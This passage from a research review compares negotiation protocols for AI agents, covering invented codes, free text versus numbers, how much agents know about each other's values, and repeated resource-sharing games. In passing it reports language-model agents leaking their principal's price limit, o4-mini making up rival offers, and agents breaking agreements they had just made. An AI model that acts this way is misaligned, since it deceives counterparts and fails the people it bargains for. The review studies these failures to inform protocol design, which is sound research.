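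Prosocial agents, which are rewarded for their combined score, came close to the maximum when they could send symbols. In one game the pool held 4 peppers, 5 cherries and 1 strawberry. Each pepper was worth 1 point to A, each cherry 7 and the strawberry 9. For B the values were 7, 0 and 10. A's first proposal, which B couldn't see, claimed the cherries and the strawberry and left B the peppers, for a combined 72 points. B then sent the string 6 6 6 4 7 4. On its next turn A left the strawberry to B as well, which raised the total to 73, the maximum. A sent six 3s on both turns.

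Results from the probe classifiers showed the same division of labor across many games. The probes could predict B's values from the messages of prosocial pairs 81% of the time but A's only 26%, compared with 20% for a probe given blank input. B disclosed what it wanted, and A compared this with its own values and proposed a split. For selfish pairs, the probes predicted A's values 21% of the time and B's 25%, so the messages conveyed almost nothing about their values.

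A probe alone wouldn't show that A used B's messages. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster et al., 2019) describes agents whose messages predicted their own next action but had no effect on other agents. In this case, the higher joint reward is better evidence that A used the messages.

### Does a shared code require cooperation?

Cao and colleagues take these results to support a hypothesis from research on language evolution that cooperation is a prerequisite for language, meaning that agents have to share a goal before they will develop a code. The experiment supports this hypothesis less strongly than it appears to.

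This game is a poor test of what communication is worth, because prosocial agents hardly needed it. An agent that knows only its own values can keep each item worth more than 5 and give away the rest. With evenly distributed values, this rule earns an average of 70/11 points per item, or 0.93 of the maximum, without any messages. The trained agents scored 0.95 without messages, and symbols added only 0.04. That was still most of the remaining possible gain, and results also became much steadier, with the standard deviation falling from 0.11 to 0.02.

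The prosocial agents also did slightly worse when they could see each other's proposals than when they could not communicate. Cao and colleagues suspect that training got stuck because proposals already had a meaning, and the agents learned to use them only literally. When the agents always had ten turns, they did better with visible proposals than without communication, apparently because they had started to use proposals as a code.

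The failure of the selfish agents is also hard to interpret. Cao and colleagues say that theory predicts no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount, but Crawford and Sobel's result allows crude messages such as "low" and "high" to survive a moderate conflict. The selfish agents also had no memory of earlier rounds, so neither could punish the other for a misleading message, which Cao and colleagues suggest as a partial explanation. Even in a game where talk would help both sides, a learning algorithm may fail to learn to communicate.

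Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, tested the role of conflict by varying it. Their sender and receiver each have a target on a circle, a fixed angle apart. The sender sees its own target and sends one symbol, and the receiver then picks a point. Each agent's loss is the distance from that point to its own target. At 0° the agents' interests are identical, and at 180° one agent's gain is always the other's loss. Without information the receiver can only guess, so each agent's average loss is 90°.

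For each of seven angles, researchers searched 100 training configurations for the lowest combined loss. This minimum rose with the angle, and at 120° the symbols conveyed almost nothing. At smaller angles, selfish agents learned to communicate using standard reinforcement learning. This roughly matches what Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts.

More information wasn't always good for both agents. When the sender could transmit any number instead of a symbol, and the conflict was severe, the receiver learned to find its own target almost exactly, while the sender did worse than it would have without sending messages. This would count as a success if judged by the amount of information transferred. Noukhovitch and colleagues call it manipulation and reserve "communication" for cases where both sides benefit. They don't attribute the problem to continuous messages as such, since a different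 design avoided it.

They also returned to the pepper-and-cherry game. Despite several weeks of work and help from the original authors, they could not reproduce the symbols-only result for selfish agents. In their version, A took nearly everything, as it did when the agents could not communicate. To test whether a code was too hard to learn, they replaced the symbols with an easier choice, in which each agent could reveal or hide each part of its proposal. B revealed parts of its proposals and A hid everything. This was rational for A, which was already winning and would have had to share if B could see the terms.

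Noukhovitch and colleagues then changed the rules so that an agent could no longer accept a proposal it hadn't seen. The game ended only when one agent repeated the other's latest proposal. Both agents now did badly in silence. Both did better with symbols, although their combined score stayed low.

So selfish agents can learn to use cheap talk in this game if they have a reason to, and a rule about acceptance can give them one. The strong claim that language requires cooperation is therefore wrong, but it is still true that both agents must be able to gain something from messages that they can't get without them.

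Later papers disagree about how much information selfish learners will keep sharing. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a survey that connects game theory with reinforcement learning, argues that an informative code will not survive training unless it is an equilibrium. But Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, found that a learning sender can share plenty of information without any equilibrium. Their sender wants the receiver to choose a higher number than the receiver would like, as in the example of the supplier and the shop. It learns from experience which message earns the highest reward in each situation. The receiver knows the sender's current code and always gives its best response.

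They proved that no code is stable under these conditions. In their simulations, the sender used a single message for all values above some threshold. Below it, the sender revealed the value almost exactly but kept exaggerating by using the message for the next value up. Each time the receiver adjusted, the sender exaggerated again. Both sides did better than in the best equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's model.

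These findings are compatible if the survey's claim is about particular codes. No single code lasted, but the receiver always knew the current one, so the messages stayed informative. A bargaining agent that meets a stranger doesn't know the stranger's code, and would probably lose much of this benefit. But the receiver may not need perfect knowledge of the code. Calvano and colleagues cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which sender and receiver both learn and still exchange substantial information.

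Learning also reduces the benefit agents get when their interests coincide. The sender has to try random messages to learn, so the receiver can never fully trust what it hears. In the main version of the model, stable codes still achieve at least 98% of the possible benefit.

### New partners

An invented code is specific to the agents that learned it. Cao and colleagues trained one fixed agent with a community of ten others, of which either one or five were prosocial. The fixed agent could see a label identifying its partner in some runs but not others. The researchers then tested the fixed agent against only the prosocial members.

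Names mostly helped selfish agents exploit prosocial ones. With visible offers and five prosocial partners, a selfish agent that moved first got 82% of its maximum personal reward when its partners were anonymous and 100% when they had names. With one prosocial partner, names raised this figure from 81% to 96%. When one agent takes everything, the pair achieves only about 73% of the best joint total on average, so names probably made these deals less efficient as well as less fair.

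A community developed a code in only one setting, which had five prosocial members, a prosocial fixed agent that moved first, symbols as the only channel, and no names. The joint reward was nearly the same with names (0.97) as without them (0.98), but with names the agents no longer used the symbols to convey information. Cao and colleagues suspect that the fixed agent could recognize its prosocial partners by name and so did not need their messages.

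Even in the community that had a code, pairs used it differently. Correlations between pairs in how often they used each two-symbol combination ranged from −0.22 to 0.27, although every pair included the same fixed agent.

In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), pairs of agents learned to coordinate perfectly, but about half of the time the two agents interpreted the signals differently. These mismatched agents had adapted to each other's habits and could not adapt to new partners. High scores within a training pair are therefore weak evidence that a code will work in an open market.

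### Numbers and free text

Language models don't have to invent a code, so the question for them is whether words improve on numbers. Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues (2023) made this comparison with people in *Language of Bargaining*. Pairs negotiated the price of a house that was worth at least $225,000 to the seller and at most $235,000 to the buyer. In one round they could only type numbers, and in another they talked with a new partner over an audio call. Participants who disclosed their private figure lost their earnings.

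The average price was almost the same whether people exchanged only numbers ($229,900) or talked ($229,800). But people who talked reached a deal 97% of the time rather than 90%, finished in 6.5 minutes rather than 9.5, and needed about 6 new offers rather than 18. Their prices also varied much less, with a standard deviation of $3,100 rather than $10,400. The standard deviation could not have exceeded $5,000 if every price had been between the two sides' limits of $225,000 and $235,000, so some people who exchanged only numbers must have agreed to a price worse than their own limit.

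In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the price of the same house. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations, using either free text or numbers alone. The table shows the median prices and the Nash score a deal at each price would have.

| Bargainers | Price with language | Nash score | Price with numbers | Nash score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
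| People | $230,000 | 1 | $230,000 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 0.91 | $228,000 | 0.84 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 0.45 | $226,000 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0 | $225,000 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0 | $225,000 | 0 |

Free text changed the median price by $500 at most. With or without it, two of the models typically settled at the seller's limit, which gave the buyer the whole surplus. Sellers run by these two models revealed their limit early when they could send only numbers. With free text, sellers run by GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini often revealed theirs early. Free text also made the models' negotiations slightly longer, whereas people needed far fewer offers when they could talk.

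The wording of the prompt seems to have mattered more than the channel. Shah and colleagues ran further free-text negotiations in which they told the agents that one side was in a strong or weak position. GPT-4.1-mini settled at a median of $230,000 or more in all six scenarios when the prompt described the house, and at a median of $225,000 in all six when it didn't. The buyer's prompt in these scenarios also set a target price of $225,000, which was the seller's limit, so the prompt may have caused some of the lopsided deals.

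These models made little use of text to explain circumstances such as a recession or a rival buyer, although that is where text should be most useful. When the house was described, GPT-4.1-mini reached the same median price of $232,500 whether the seller was strong or weak, and o4-mini's price was higher for the weak seller ($235,000) than for the strong one ($226,300).

Shah and colleagues tested four small, now old models from one company, which isn't enough to establish their conclusion that better models do not negotiate better. Their comparison also covers prices and the pattern of concessions, so it doesn't show whether text helps models reach a deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* suggests that it helps a little, since agreement on supply contracts fell to 96.4% without free text.

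*GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) varies the form of communication along with other settings in more than 80,000 games with 13 language models. Whether agents used free language or structured messages significantly affected both efficiency and fairness. But each setting's effect depended on the other settings and on which models were playing, so the effect of free text probably can't be reduced to a single number.

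Words may matter more when there are no binding offers. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had copies of GPT-4o play the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games in which each player cooperates or defects. The prompt gave each agent a cooperative or a selfish personality. The agents could write in English, exchange strings of ten numbers, or send nothing. As a control, some received random numbers. Each combination ran 50 times as a single round and 20 times as a series of ten rounds.

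In single rounds, the effect of English depended on which agents were playing. Two selfish agents cooperated more in the Prisoner's Dilemma when they could write to each other in English, but not when they sent numbers. When a cooperative agent played a selfish one, both English and ordinary decimal numbers reduced cooperation. The same happened in the Stag Hunt, a game where cooperating gives the best result if the other player also cooperates. In the two remaining games, messages made almost no difference.

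After ten rounds, mixed pairs cooperated more with English than with any other channel in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, as did selfish pairs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The course of cooperation under English over the ten rounds correlated only slightly more with the course under numbers (up to 0.49) than with the course under silence (up to 0.44).

Buscemi and colleagues also report that repetition often reduced cooperation. However, they measured cooperation in the tenth round, and they had told the agents there would be ten. In theory, cooperation should be lowest in a known last round, so it may have been higher in earlier rounds.

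People may not be able to follow what agents exchange even when the agents can send only numbers. The number strings had regular patterns, but the researchers could not fully work out what the patterns meant.

### Matching the form to the purpose

Binding offers are the best way to state the terms of a deal in nearly every protocol. They were the only channel that helped selfish learners in the original version of Cao and colleagues' game. Each side can see what it is agreeing to, and software can check that the offer is legal. Their weakness is that they don't show why an agent wants something. An agent that asks for four peppers may value the peppers or plan to trade them for something else.

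Agents with several issues to settle need some way to state their priorities. The prosocial agents used invented symbols for this, but language models could fill in a form that ranks the items. A ranking is easy to read, works between agents that haven't interacted before, and is easier to believe than a claim about a reservation price. None of these experiments tested such a form, so its value is a guess.

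Invented symbols suit agents that train together, share a reward, and will keep the same partners. They are a poor choice in an open market or when someone has to audit the messages.

When language models haggle over a single price, designers can probably remove free text without losing much. Removing it also prevents some lies. In the house negotiations, o4-mini invented an alternative offer 7% of the time when it could write freely, compared with 3% for people. An agent that can only send numbers can't make up a rival buyer, though it can still pretend that its limit is higher than it is.

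Free text is worth its risks when the designer can't list the possible terms in advance, when agents have to coordinate without binding offers, or when one of the bargainers is a person. It should have its own channel alongside the formal offers, as in Bergemann and colleagues' game.

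## Deciding what agents know about each other

A protocol's designer also decides whether agents know nothing about each other's values, get a hint, or see the exact figures. Learning more can't hurt lone decision-makers, who can ignore whatever they don't need, but it can hurt bargainers, because the other side may use the same information to demand more.

### Finding value and capturing it

Information helps bargainers find deals that create a surplus, and it helps each of them capture a larger share of that surplus. These two effects are close to what negotiation researchers and *PieArena* call value creation and value claiming.

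Suppose the seller in the $40/$80 game can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer and knows only that the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. A price *p* earns the seller *p* − 40 with probability (100 − *p*)/100. The seller's expected profit is highest at $70, so it asks for that price, and the buyer, who values the item at $80, accepts and gains $10. If the buyer reveals its value, the seller asks for just under $80 and the buyer gains almost nothing.

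But a buyer who values the item at $60 would refuse to pay $70, and the pair would miss out on a surplus of $20. A seller who knew the buyer's valuation would ask for just under $60 and make the sale. The table shows how the possible gains divide on average, across all buyers who value the item at more than $40.

| What the seller knows | Seller gets | Buyer gets | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about this buyer | 50% | 25% | 25% |
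| Whether the value is above or below $70 | 62.5% | 31.25% | 6.25% |
| The exact value | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With the hint, the seller asks for $70 if the buyer's value is above $70 and $55 if it is below. Both sides do better than when the value is kept secret. Revealing the exact value removes the remaining waste but gives the seller the whole surplus. The hint has to come from a reliable source, because a buyer with a value of $80 would rather claim a value below $70 and pay $55.

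In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) used a scripted opponent to measure how much an agent loses by revealing its limit. Once an agent discloses its limit, the opponent offers exactly that amount and refuses to change its offer. A careful rule-based agent averaged 0.70 on a scale where 0 is a deal at its limit and 1 is the best achievable deal. Adding one sentence that stated the limit reduced this average to 0.00. The opponent was designed as a worst case, but the 17 open-weight language models in the same test did disclose their principal's limit, in 2% to 80% of negotiations.

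Language models often fail to use the information they have to their advantage, as Miceli-Barone and colleagues also found. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025, negotiate a car sale with ten terms. Some agents received a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. Giving both sides this summary raised their combined score only from 1.096 to 1.148, where each side's ideal deal counts as 1. When only the seller had one, the buyer did better and the seller did worse. The seller's reasoning correctly identified what the buyer wanted, but the seller then tended to concede it without getting enough in return.

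### Ten models in three markets

Newer models can be much better at capturing value. The most thorough test is by Erdogan and colleagues, who ran ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in three markets. In each market they kept the rules and instructions fixed and changed only what the agents knew. In the main tests, all the agents in a market were copies of the same model.

| Market | Least information | Coarse information | Full information |
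|---|---|---|---|
| Trade: two agents exchange two resources | Own values | Also how the other agent ranks the resources | Also the other agent's exact values |
| Bargaining: a seller and a buyer agree on a price | Own figure | Also that a profitable price exists | Both exact figures |
| Auction: three buyers and three sellers submit one price each | Own figure | Also the order of the buyers by value and of the sellers by cost | All exact figures |

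They scored outcomes by efficiency in trade and auctions, and by the Nash score in bargaining. They then compared each score with that of the best opportunity the agents had created. In trade and bargaining, this was the best proposal that harmed neither side. In auctions, it was the total gain if every profitable pair formed by the submitted prices had traded. A large gap means that the agents created opportunities for gain but didn't take them.

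**Trade.** In one market that fits their design, agent A has three units of X and one of Y, and agent B has one of X and three of Y. A values each X at 5 and each Y at 95, while B values each X at 55 and each Y at 45. If they swap three X for three Y, A gains 270 and B gains 30, for a total of 300, the maximum. If B instead gives only one Y for the three X, B gains 120 and A still gains 80, but the total falls to 200.

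B can find the best swap if it knows only that A prefers Y. If B knows A's exact values, it can also see that A would still profit from the lopsided swap.

In auctions, everyone submits a price at the same time and can't revise it afterward. Software pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair trades at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the asking price.

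The table shows the efficiency of some of the models in the trade and auction markets.

| Market | Model | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
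| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

In trade, exact values helped the two models that had done badly with rankings and hurt the two that had already found almost all the available gains. GPT-6 Sol's losses came largely from harder bargaining. In markets like the example, where B had more room to make lopsided demands, B's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum total and A's fell by 22.5%. Counteroffers that raised the proposer's gain while shrinking the total rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. GPT-6 Luna also made more of these counteroffers, but its overall result improved, so they don't always do net harm.

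In auctions, full disclosure lowered efficiency for nine of the ten models, all but Gemini 3.7 Flash. The prices still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, and those pairs could have produced more than 99% of the possible gains, but too many bids were below the matching asking price. Suppose a buyer and a seller both know that the item costs the seller $40 and is worth $80 to the buyer. Both would gain from trading at any price in between, but if the seller asks for $70 and the buyer bids $50 to get a better deal, they don't trade. Wider margins between cost and value leave more room for such mismatches, and nine models lost efficiency in the markets with the widest margins.

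With a limit of four messages, copies of GPT-5.1 reached a deal in 70% of negotiations when they knew only that a profitable price existed, and in 93.3% when they knew both figures. However, the average Nash score of those deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24. In the $40/$80 game, a score of 0.84 corresponds to a price of $52 or $68, and a score of 0.24 to a price of about $42.60 or $77.40. With failed negotiations counted as zero, the average still fell, from about 0.59 to 0.22.

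In the earlier results for Grok 4.7, deals became very uneven under full disclosure even though the agents had found nearly equal splits. The best proposal in each negotiation improved from an average of 0.79 to 0.97 with six messages, but the agents settled on a different split.

GPT-5.1 also bargained closer to the deadline when it knew both figures. Negotiations reached the last possible offer in 17 of 30 six-message games, compared with 5 of 30 under coarse disclosure. In 13 of those 17, the agent demanded more than it had in its previous proposal.

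Exact figures can also make a split more even, because an agent can use them to judge what would be fair as well as how much it can demand. In a 1979 experiment reviewed in Roth and Malouf's *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (1982), pairs of people divided lottery tickets that gave one player a chance at $1.25 and the other a chance at $3.75. Players who knew only their own prize split the tickets almost equally. When both players knew both prizes, the one with the smaller prize got about 35 percentage points more of the tickets, which moved the pair toward equal expected winnings. Claude Opus 5.5 behaved somewhat similarly, averaging a Nash score of 0.92 in its six-message deals under full disclosure.

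### What changes the answer

Longer negotiations made full disclosure much less harmful in bargaining. When the limit increased from two messages to six, the average Nash score rose from 0.06 to 0.83 for GPT-6 Sol's deals and from 0.24 to 0.92 for Claude Opus 5.5's. With a six-message limit, seven of the ten models scored higher overall with exact figures than with the hint. The exceptions were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7.

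Exact figures help an agent most when it can make an offer. In the two-message negotiations described earlier, GPT-5.1 sellers with exact figures took almost the whole surplus when they opened and almost none when they responded. Under coarse disclosure, they took 68.8% when they opened and 27.4% when they responded.

Erdogan and colleagues also gave one side exact figures and the other no information. In two-message games, informed sellers who made the first offer did better than under coarse disclosure for all ten models. When the buyer made the first offer, the same information left sellers no better off for nine of the ten, as a seller who can only accept or reject has little use for the buyer's limit.

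Rankings had an advantage in the two-resource markets. Every agent valued one resource at 45 or less and the other at 55 or more, and held more of the one it valued less. Swapping all units of each agent's more abundant resource therefore always produced the highest total value, and agents could identify that swap from a ranking alone.

With ten resources, swapping everything achieved only 43% to 72% of the maximum, because some transfers reduced the total. To decide which resources to leave out, agents needed to know how much the other side valued each one. Full disclosure now improved the best proposal for all ten models and the outcome for nine, while GPT-6 Sol's outcome barely changed. GPT-5.1's efficiency rose from 63.8% to 80.4%.

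**The size of the surplus.** The researchers also tested all six pairings of four of the models. In bargaining, exact figures raised every pair's score by 8 to 78 percentage points when the surplus was $15 or less. When it was more than $35, the three pairs that included GPT-5.1 scored 13 to 28 points lower with exact figures, while the other three scored 2 to 9 points higher. In auctions, all six pairs scored 5 to 15 points lower.

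People show a similar pattern. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2023), pairs negotiated over three items. Complete information raised agreement on items with a small surplus from 57% to 81%, but lowered it on items with a large surplus from 91% to 79%. People can easily miss a small surplus without this information, while a large surplus gives them more to fight over. People who had proposed keeping more than half for themselves in a separate game were also less likely to reach a deal.

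Exact values can go to a mediator instead of the bargainers. In another version of the trade game, a third copy of the model received the information and proposed a single exchange, which took place if both agents accepted it. The mediator was told to maximize the total gain and could not enforce anything. For all four models tested, mediation worked best with exact values and came close to the maximum. When the agents bargained directly in the same markets, they did better with rankings.

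With rankings or less information, direct bargaining also beat the mediator, which had to guess what the agents could have asked each other. The researchers gave the mediator a large advantage by telling it the true values. A real mediator would have to ask the agents, who might lie to get a better deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit on what bargainers with private information can achieve also applies to mediators.

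### What agents disclose by talking

Agents who start with little information can learn more by asking questions and studying each other's offers. In the two-resource game, raising the limit from two messages to twelve improved GPT-5.1's efficiency by 30.6 percentage points when agents knew only their own values, but by 2.8 points when they knew everything. Eight of the ten models gained more from extra messages when they started with the least information. The test used only six markets, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but dialogue seems to make up for some of the information agents lack at the start.

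Agents can reach poor deals even when they disclose their preferences. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 pairs of language-model agents negotiated over several issues and agreed 96.2% of the time, in about six turns. Both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue, yet 76.6% of deals settled on a different one. The average deal lost 20.5% of the possible joint value. The loss was 19.5% when agents disclosed their preferences honestly and 21.6% when they disclosed them strategically, a difference small enough to be chance. Much of the problem was that the agents didn't notice or use what they could have learned.

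Agents can also reveal information in conversation that they should keep private. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had a buyer agent shop for headphones on behalf of imaginary consumers who would pay between $50 and $500. Another model then read the conversation and estimated the most the consumer would pay. For each additional $100 the consumer would pay, the estimate rose by only $21 when the buyer agent had an exact budget and instructions to keep it secret. It rose by $100 when the agent instead had a description of the consumer, such as a consultant who travels often.

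Deleting personal details from the conversations barely helped. The estimate still rose by $93 because the agent's questions and choices were revealing enough. The researchers had written each description to suggest a particular budget, so the test partly shows that two language models associate the same budgets with the same kinds of people. Real shoppers' budgets are probably harder to infer. Still, a protocol that hides the buyer's limit won't keep it private if the behavior of the buyer's agent suggests a large budget.

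### Choosing how much to disclose

The case for coarse disclosure is strongest when a hint is enough to identify a good deal, because extra detail then mostly helps agents claim a larger share of the value. Bochet and colleagues told some pairs only the total surplus across the three items. Suppose a buyer values each item at $50, and the seller's costs are $40, $90 and $40. The total surplus is $20, from trading the first and third items. A buyer that wants half of the surplus can offer $10 less than its own value for every possible bundle: $40 for any one item, $90 for any two and $140 for all three. The seller gains most by selling the first and third items for $90. This is the efficient trade, and neither side has had to disclose its value for any item.

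People didn't follow this method exactly, but the hint worked. They traded 72% of the small-surplus items, which was not significantly different from the 81% traded under complete information. When the protocol allowed only single-item offers, they traded 54%. A hint is therefore useful only if the protocol lets agents make offers that use it.

The case for full disclosure is strongest when good deals are hard to find or bad ones are hard to recognize. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept 13 losing deals in the bargaining game: eight when it knew only its own figure, five when it had the hint, and none when it knew both figures. Shapira and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025 and included many pairs with nothing to gain from trade. When the agents could exchange text and had ten turns, knowing each other's valuations raised efficiency by about 8 percentage points. In a separate game,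 the agents divided a fixed sum, and knowing how quickly delay cost the other side money slightly lowered both efficiency and fairness. There was no better deal for this information to reveal, but it did show an agent how hard it could push.

The exact numbers from Erdogan and colleagues call for caution for several reasons. They knew what every outcome was worth to every agent, whereas people's preferences are often vague and may change during a negotiation. They chose the markets to bring out particular problems, and left out bargaining pairs with no surplus, so the hint that a profitable price existed was always true. The bargaining results for each model and message limit come from 15 pairs of figures, each played with both starting roles.

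They also collected only one response to each input, so their error bars cover differences between markets but not randomness in the models' responses. All the models ran at a low reasoning setting and might have found better trades at a higher one. The instructions for the trade game told agents to seek the highest gain the other side would probably accept, and not to settle for an offer just because it was profitable. Agents with gentler instructions might have used exact values less aggressively.

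Even so, the evidence supports disclosing enough for agents to find a good deal and adding detail only if it improves the final outcome. Designers can check this in a trial by comparing the best proposals with the deals that agents actually reach. If the best proposals are poor, the agents need more information or more messages. If the proposals are good but the deals are not, more detail will probably make the deals worse, so the designer should disclose less or give the detail to a trusted mediator instead.

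Sharing agents' exact values with each other is a good default for trades over many resources but a bad one for one-shot auctions. When agents bargain over a single price, whether to share them depends on the model and the number of messages. A designer who can't control which models take part should probably disclose only whether a profitable price exists, and accept that some deals with a small surplus will fail.

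## Conversation between language models over repeated rounds

Agents can know each other's values exactly and still fail to cooperate, because they also have to agree on a plan and carry it out. In a market with binding offers, software carries out what the agents agree to. Agents that have only cheap talk must remember their agreement and act on it themselves, often over several rounds.

### A game with shared supplies

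The purchasing game of Yao and colleagues, described earlier, has no binding offers. Two agents send up to five messages each, then order from a stock of 10 wood, 10 stone and 6 gold. Each agent has $18 to spend on at most two materials, and has three private projects that turn materials into points. A collision occurs when their combined orders for a material exceed the stock, and it leaves both with nothing. Afterward, each agent sees what the other ordered but not how many points the other earned. A game lasts four rounds.

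In one scenario, agent A earns 9 points for every three stone, and agent B earns 9 points for every three stone and one wood. Their other projects are worth less. The stock has ten stone, enough for three of these projects, so either agent could earn 27 points if it had the stock to itself. If one agent takes six stone and the other four, they earn 18 and 9 points. The best joint plan earns 29 points but is much less equal. One agent takes nine stone and earns 27 points, while the other earns 2 from a project that uses gold.

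Yao and colleagues measure conflict by dividing the best joint total by the sum of what each agent could earn alone, which here gives 29/54, or 0.54. They used scenarios with ratios of about 0.5 (strong conflict), 0.8 (moderate conflict) and 1 (no conflict, since both agents can have their best result at once). They also varied whether an agent kept the same partner and whether the projects changed between rounds. For each of these 12 conditions, they ran ten games with each of the six pairings of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, for a total of 720 games.

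### What talk added

The table compares pairs that could talk with pairs that couldn't. All of them were copies of one model.

| Conflict | Messages | Efficiency | Rounds without a collision | Rounds with the best joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | No | 18.0% | 21.8% | 7.5% |
| Strong | Yes | 63.2% | 69.5% | 33.0% |
| Moderate | No | 29.0% | 33.0% | 19% |
| Moderate | Yes | 75.3% | 81.2% | 55% |
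| None | No | 56.8% | 61.5% | 39.7% |
| None | Yes | 87.2% | 91.2% | 70.2% |

Talking helped even when the agents' goals were compatible. Several plans may suit both agents, and agents that don't talk can choose plans that conflict.

Most of the gain in efficiency came from avoiding collisions. Under strong conflict, efficiency in the rounds without a collision was 83% without messages and 91% with them. Because a collision scores zero, these figures are the overall efficiency divided by the share of rounds without a collision. If messages had prevented the same number of collisions and done nothing else, overall efficiency would still have risen from 18% to about 57%.

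A game that punishes collisions this severely will reward almost any way of coordinating, so a fixed rule about who buys stone in which round might have worked nearly as well as conversation. Yao and colleagues didn't run a control in which software announces a plan, so it's unclear how much of the benefit required negotiation. The silent baseline is also small, with 32 rounds for each combination of model, partner condition and level of conflict, and it doesn't include pairs of different models.

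Pairs of different models often did better than two copies of the same model. Under strong conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together reached an efficiency of 79.8%, compared with 63.7% for two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 68.2% for two copies of GPT-5 mini. The difference again came from collisions, which happened in 10.6% of the mixed pair's rounds but in 30.0% and 22.7% of the self-play rounds. The mixed pair found the best joint plan slightly less often than two copies of GPT-5 mini. Perhaps two copies of a model are more likely to grab the same material at the same time, but the experiment doesn't show why the mixed pair collided less.

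The advantage of mixed pairs shrank as conflict decreased, and having a weak partner began to hurt performance. When goals were compatible, GPT-5 mini achieved 94.0% with a copy of itself but 87.4% with Qwen 3.5 Flash.

### Four ways a conversation fails

In 81.7% of games, the pair reached the best joint plan in at least one round. Yao and colleagues attribute the remaining shortfall to four failures.

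In half of the games, the researchers erased one agent's memory after every round, so the pair could not build on a shared history. This lowered the share of rounds with the best joint plan by 7.7 percentage points for pairs of Qwen 3.5 Flash and by 6.3 points for pairs of GPT-5 mini. Pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better with the erasure, possibly because they more often used all their messages instead of ordering early.

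History can also hurt coordination, because agents stick to early plans. Pairs repeated their orders 0.6% of the time after a collision, but 29.2% of the time after a round that avoided a collision and missed the best plan. The latter rate was 40.7% for pairs that stayed together and 15.9% for pairs in which one agent lost its memory. This is why Qwen pairs with compatible goals found the best plan more often when one agent lost its memory (50% of rounds rather than 38%).

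Repeating a decent plan may be sensible caution, though. In the stone scenario, a pair that earns 27 points could gain at most 2 more, while a collision would leave it with nothing. Looking for a better plan is therefore worthwhile only if it adds less than about 7 percentage points to the risk of a collision.

Yao and colleagues also found that agents gave in to early suggestions. In 12.9% of rounds, one agent told the other how much to buy, typically in its first message, before it knew anything about the other's projects. In the first round of games with fixed projects, partners followed 20.4% of these suggestions exactly. About 60% of the suggestions that partners followed led to the best joint plan, compared with roughly 52% of all rounds, which doesn't support the researchers' view that following them was harmful. Compliance looks harmful only in games where the projects kept changing,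 in which the figure was 41%.

The third failure is splitting materials equally. In 12.5% of rounds, both agents ordered the same amount of a material, and about half of those rounds (6.1% of all rounds) missed the best joint plan. In one game, each agent wanted six of the ten stone and offered four to the other, and they compromised on five each. In the stone scenario, a six-four split is enough for three of the 9-point projects, while five each is enough for only two.

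However, an agent can have good reasons to refuse the best joint plan. Each agent had instructions to maximize its own reward, and in the stone scenario the best plan leaves one of them with 2 points. Accepting that makes sense only if the agents take turns, in which case each would average 14.5 points a round, compared with 13.5 if they took turns at the larger share of a six-to-four split. For that extra point a round, the agent that takes the 2 points first has to rely on a partner that isn't bound to return the favor. Both also knew that the fourth round was the last, so neither could punish a betrayal in that round. In games with fixed projects, only 2.2% of pairs took turns throughout.

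The most damaging failure is when an agent makes an agreement and then breaks it when it acts. A language model that read the transcripts found a broken commitment in 41.7% of the rounds that ended in a collision, compared with 7.4% of those that reached the best plan.

Yao and colleagues describe two forms of this. In one game, an agent proposed to take 2 stone and 8 wood and leave its partner 8 stone and 2 wood. The partner, GPT-5 mini, accepted and placed its order. The proposer then worked out its own order from scratch, noticed that 10 wood would let it run its best project twice, and ordered that much. The two orders came to 12 wood when only 10 were available, so both agents got nothing. The researchers call this "proposer amnesia", but the agent had forgotten only part of the deal, since in its private reasoning it mentioned the stone its partner would take but not the wood.

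In the other form, the agent recalls the deal but departs from it. In the stone scenario, Qwen 3.5 Flash offered to take six stone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to take the other four. Qwen then calculated that it could earn 27 points with more stone, announced that it would take all ten, and did so. Orders for stone totaled 14.

In both games the partner had already submitted its order and could no longer react. The protocol was flawed as well as the agents, because it made one side's order final while the other could still revise its own.

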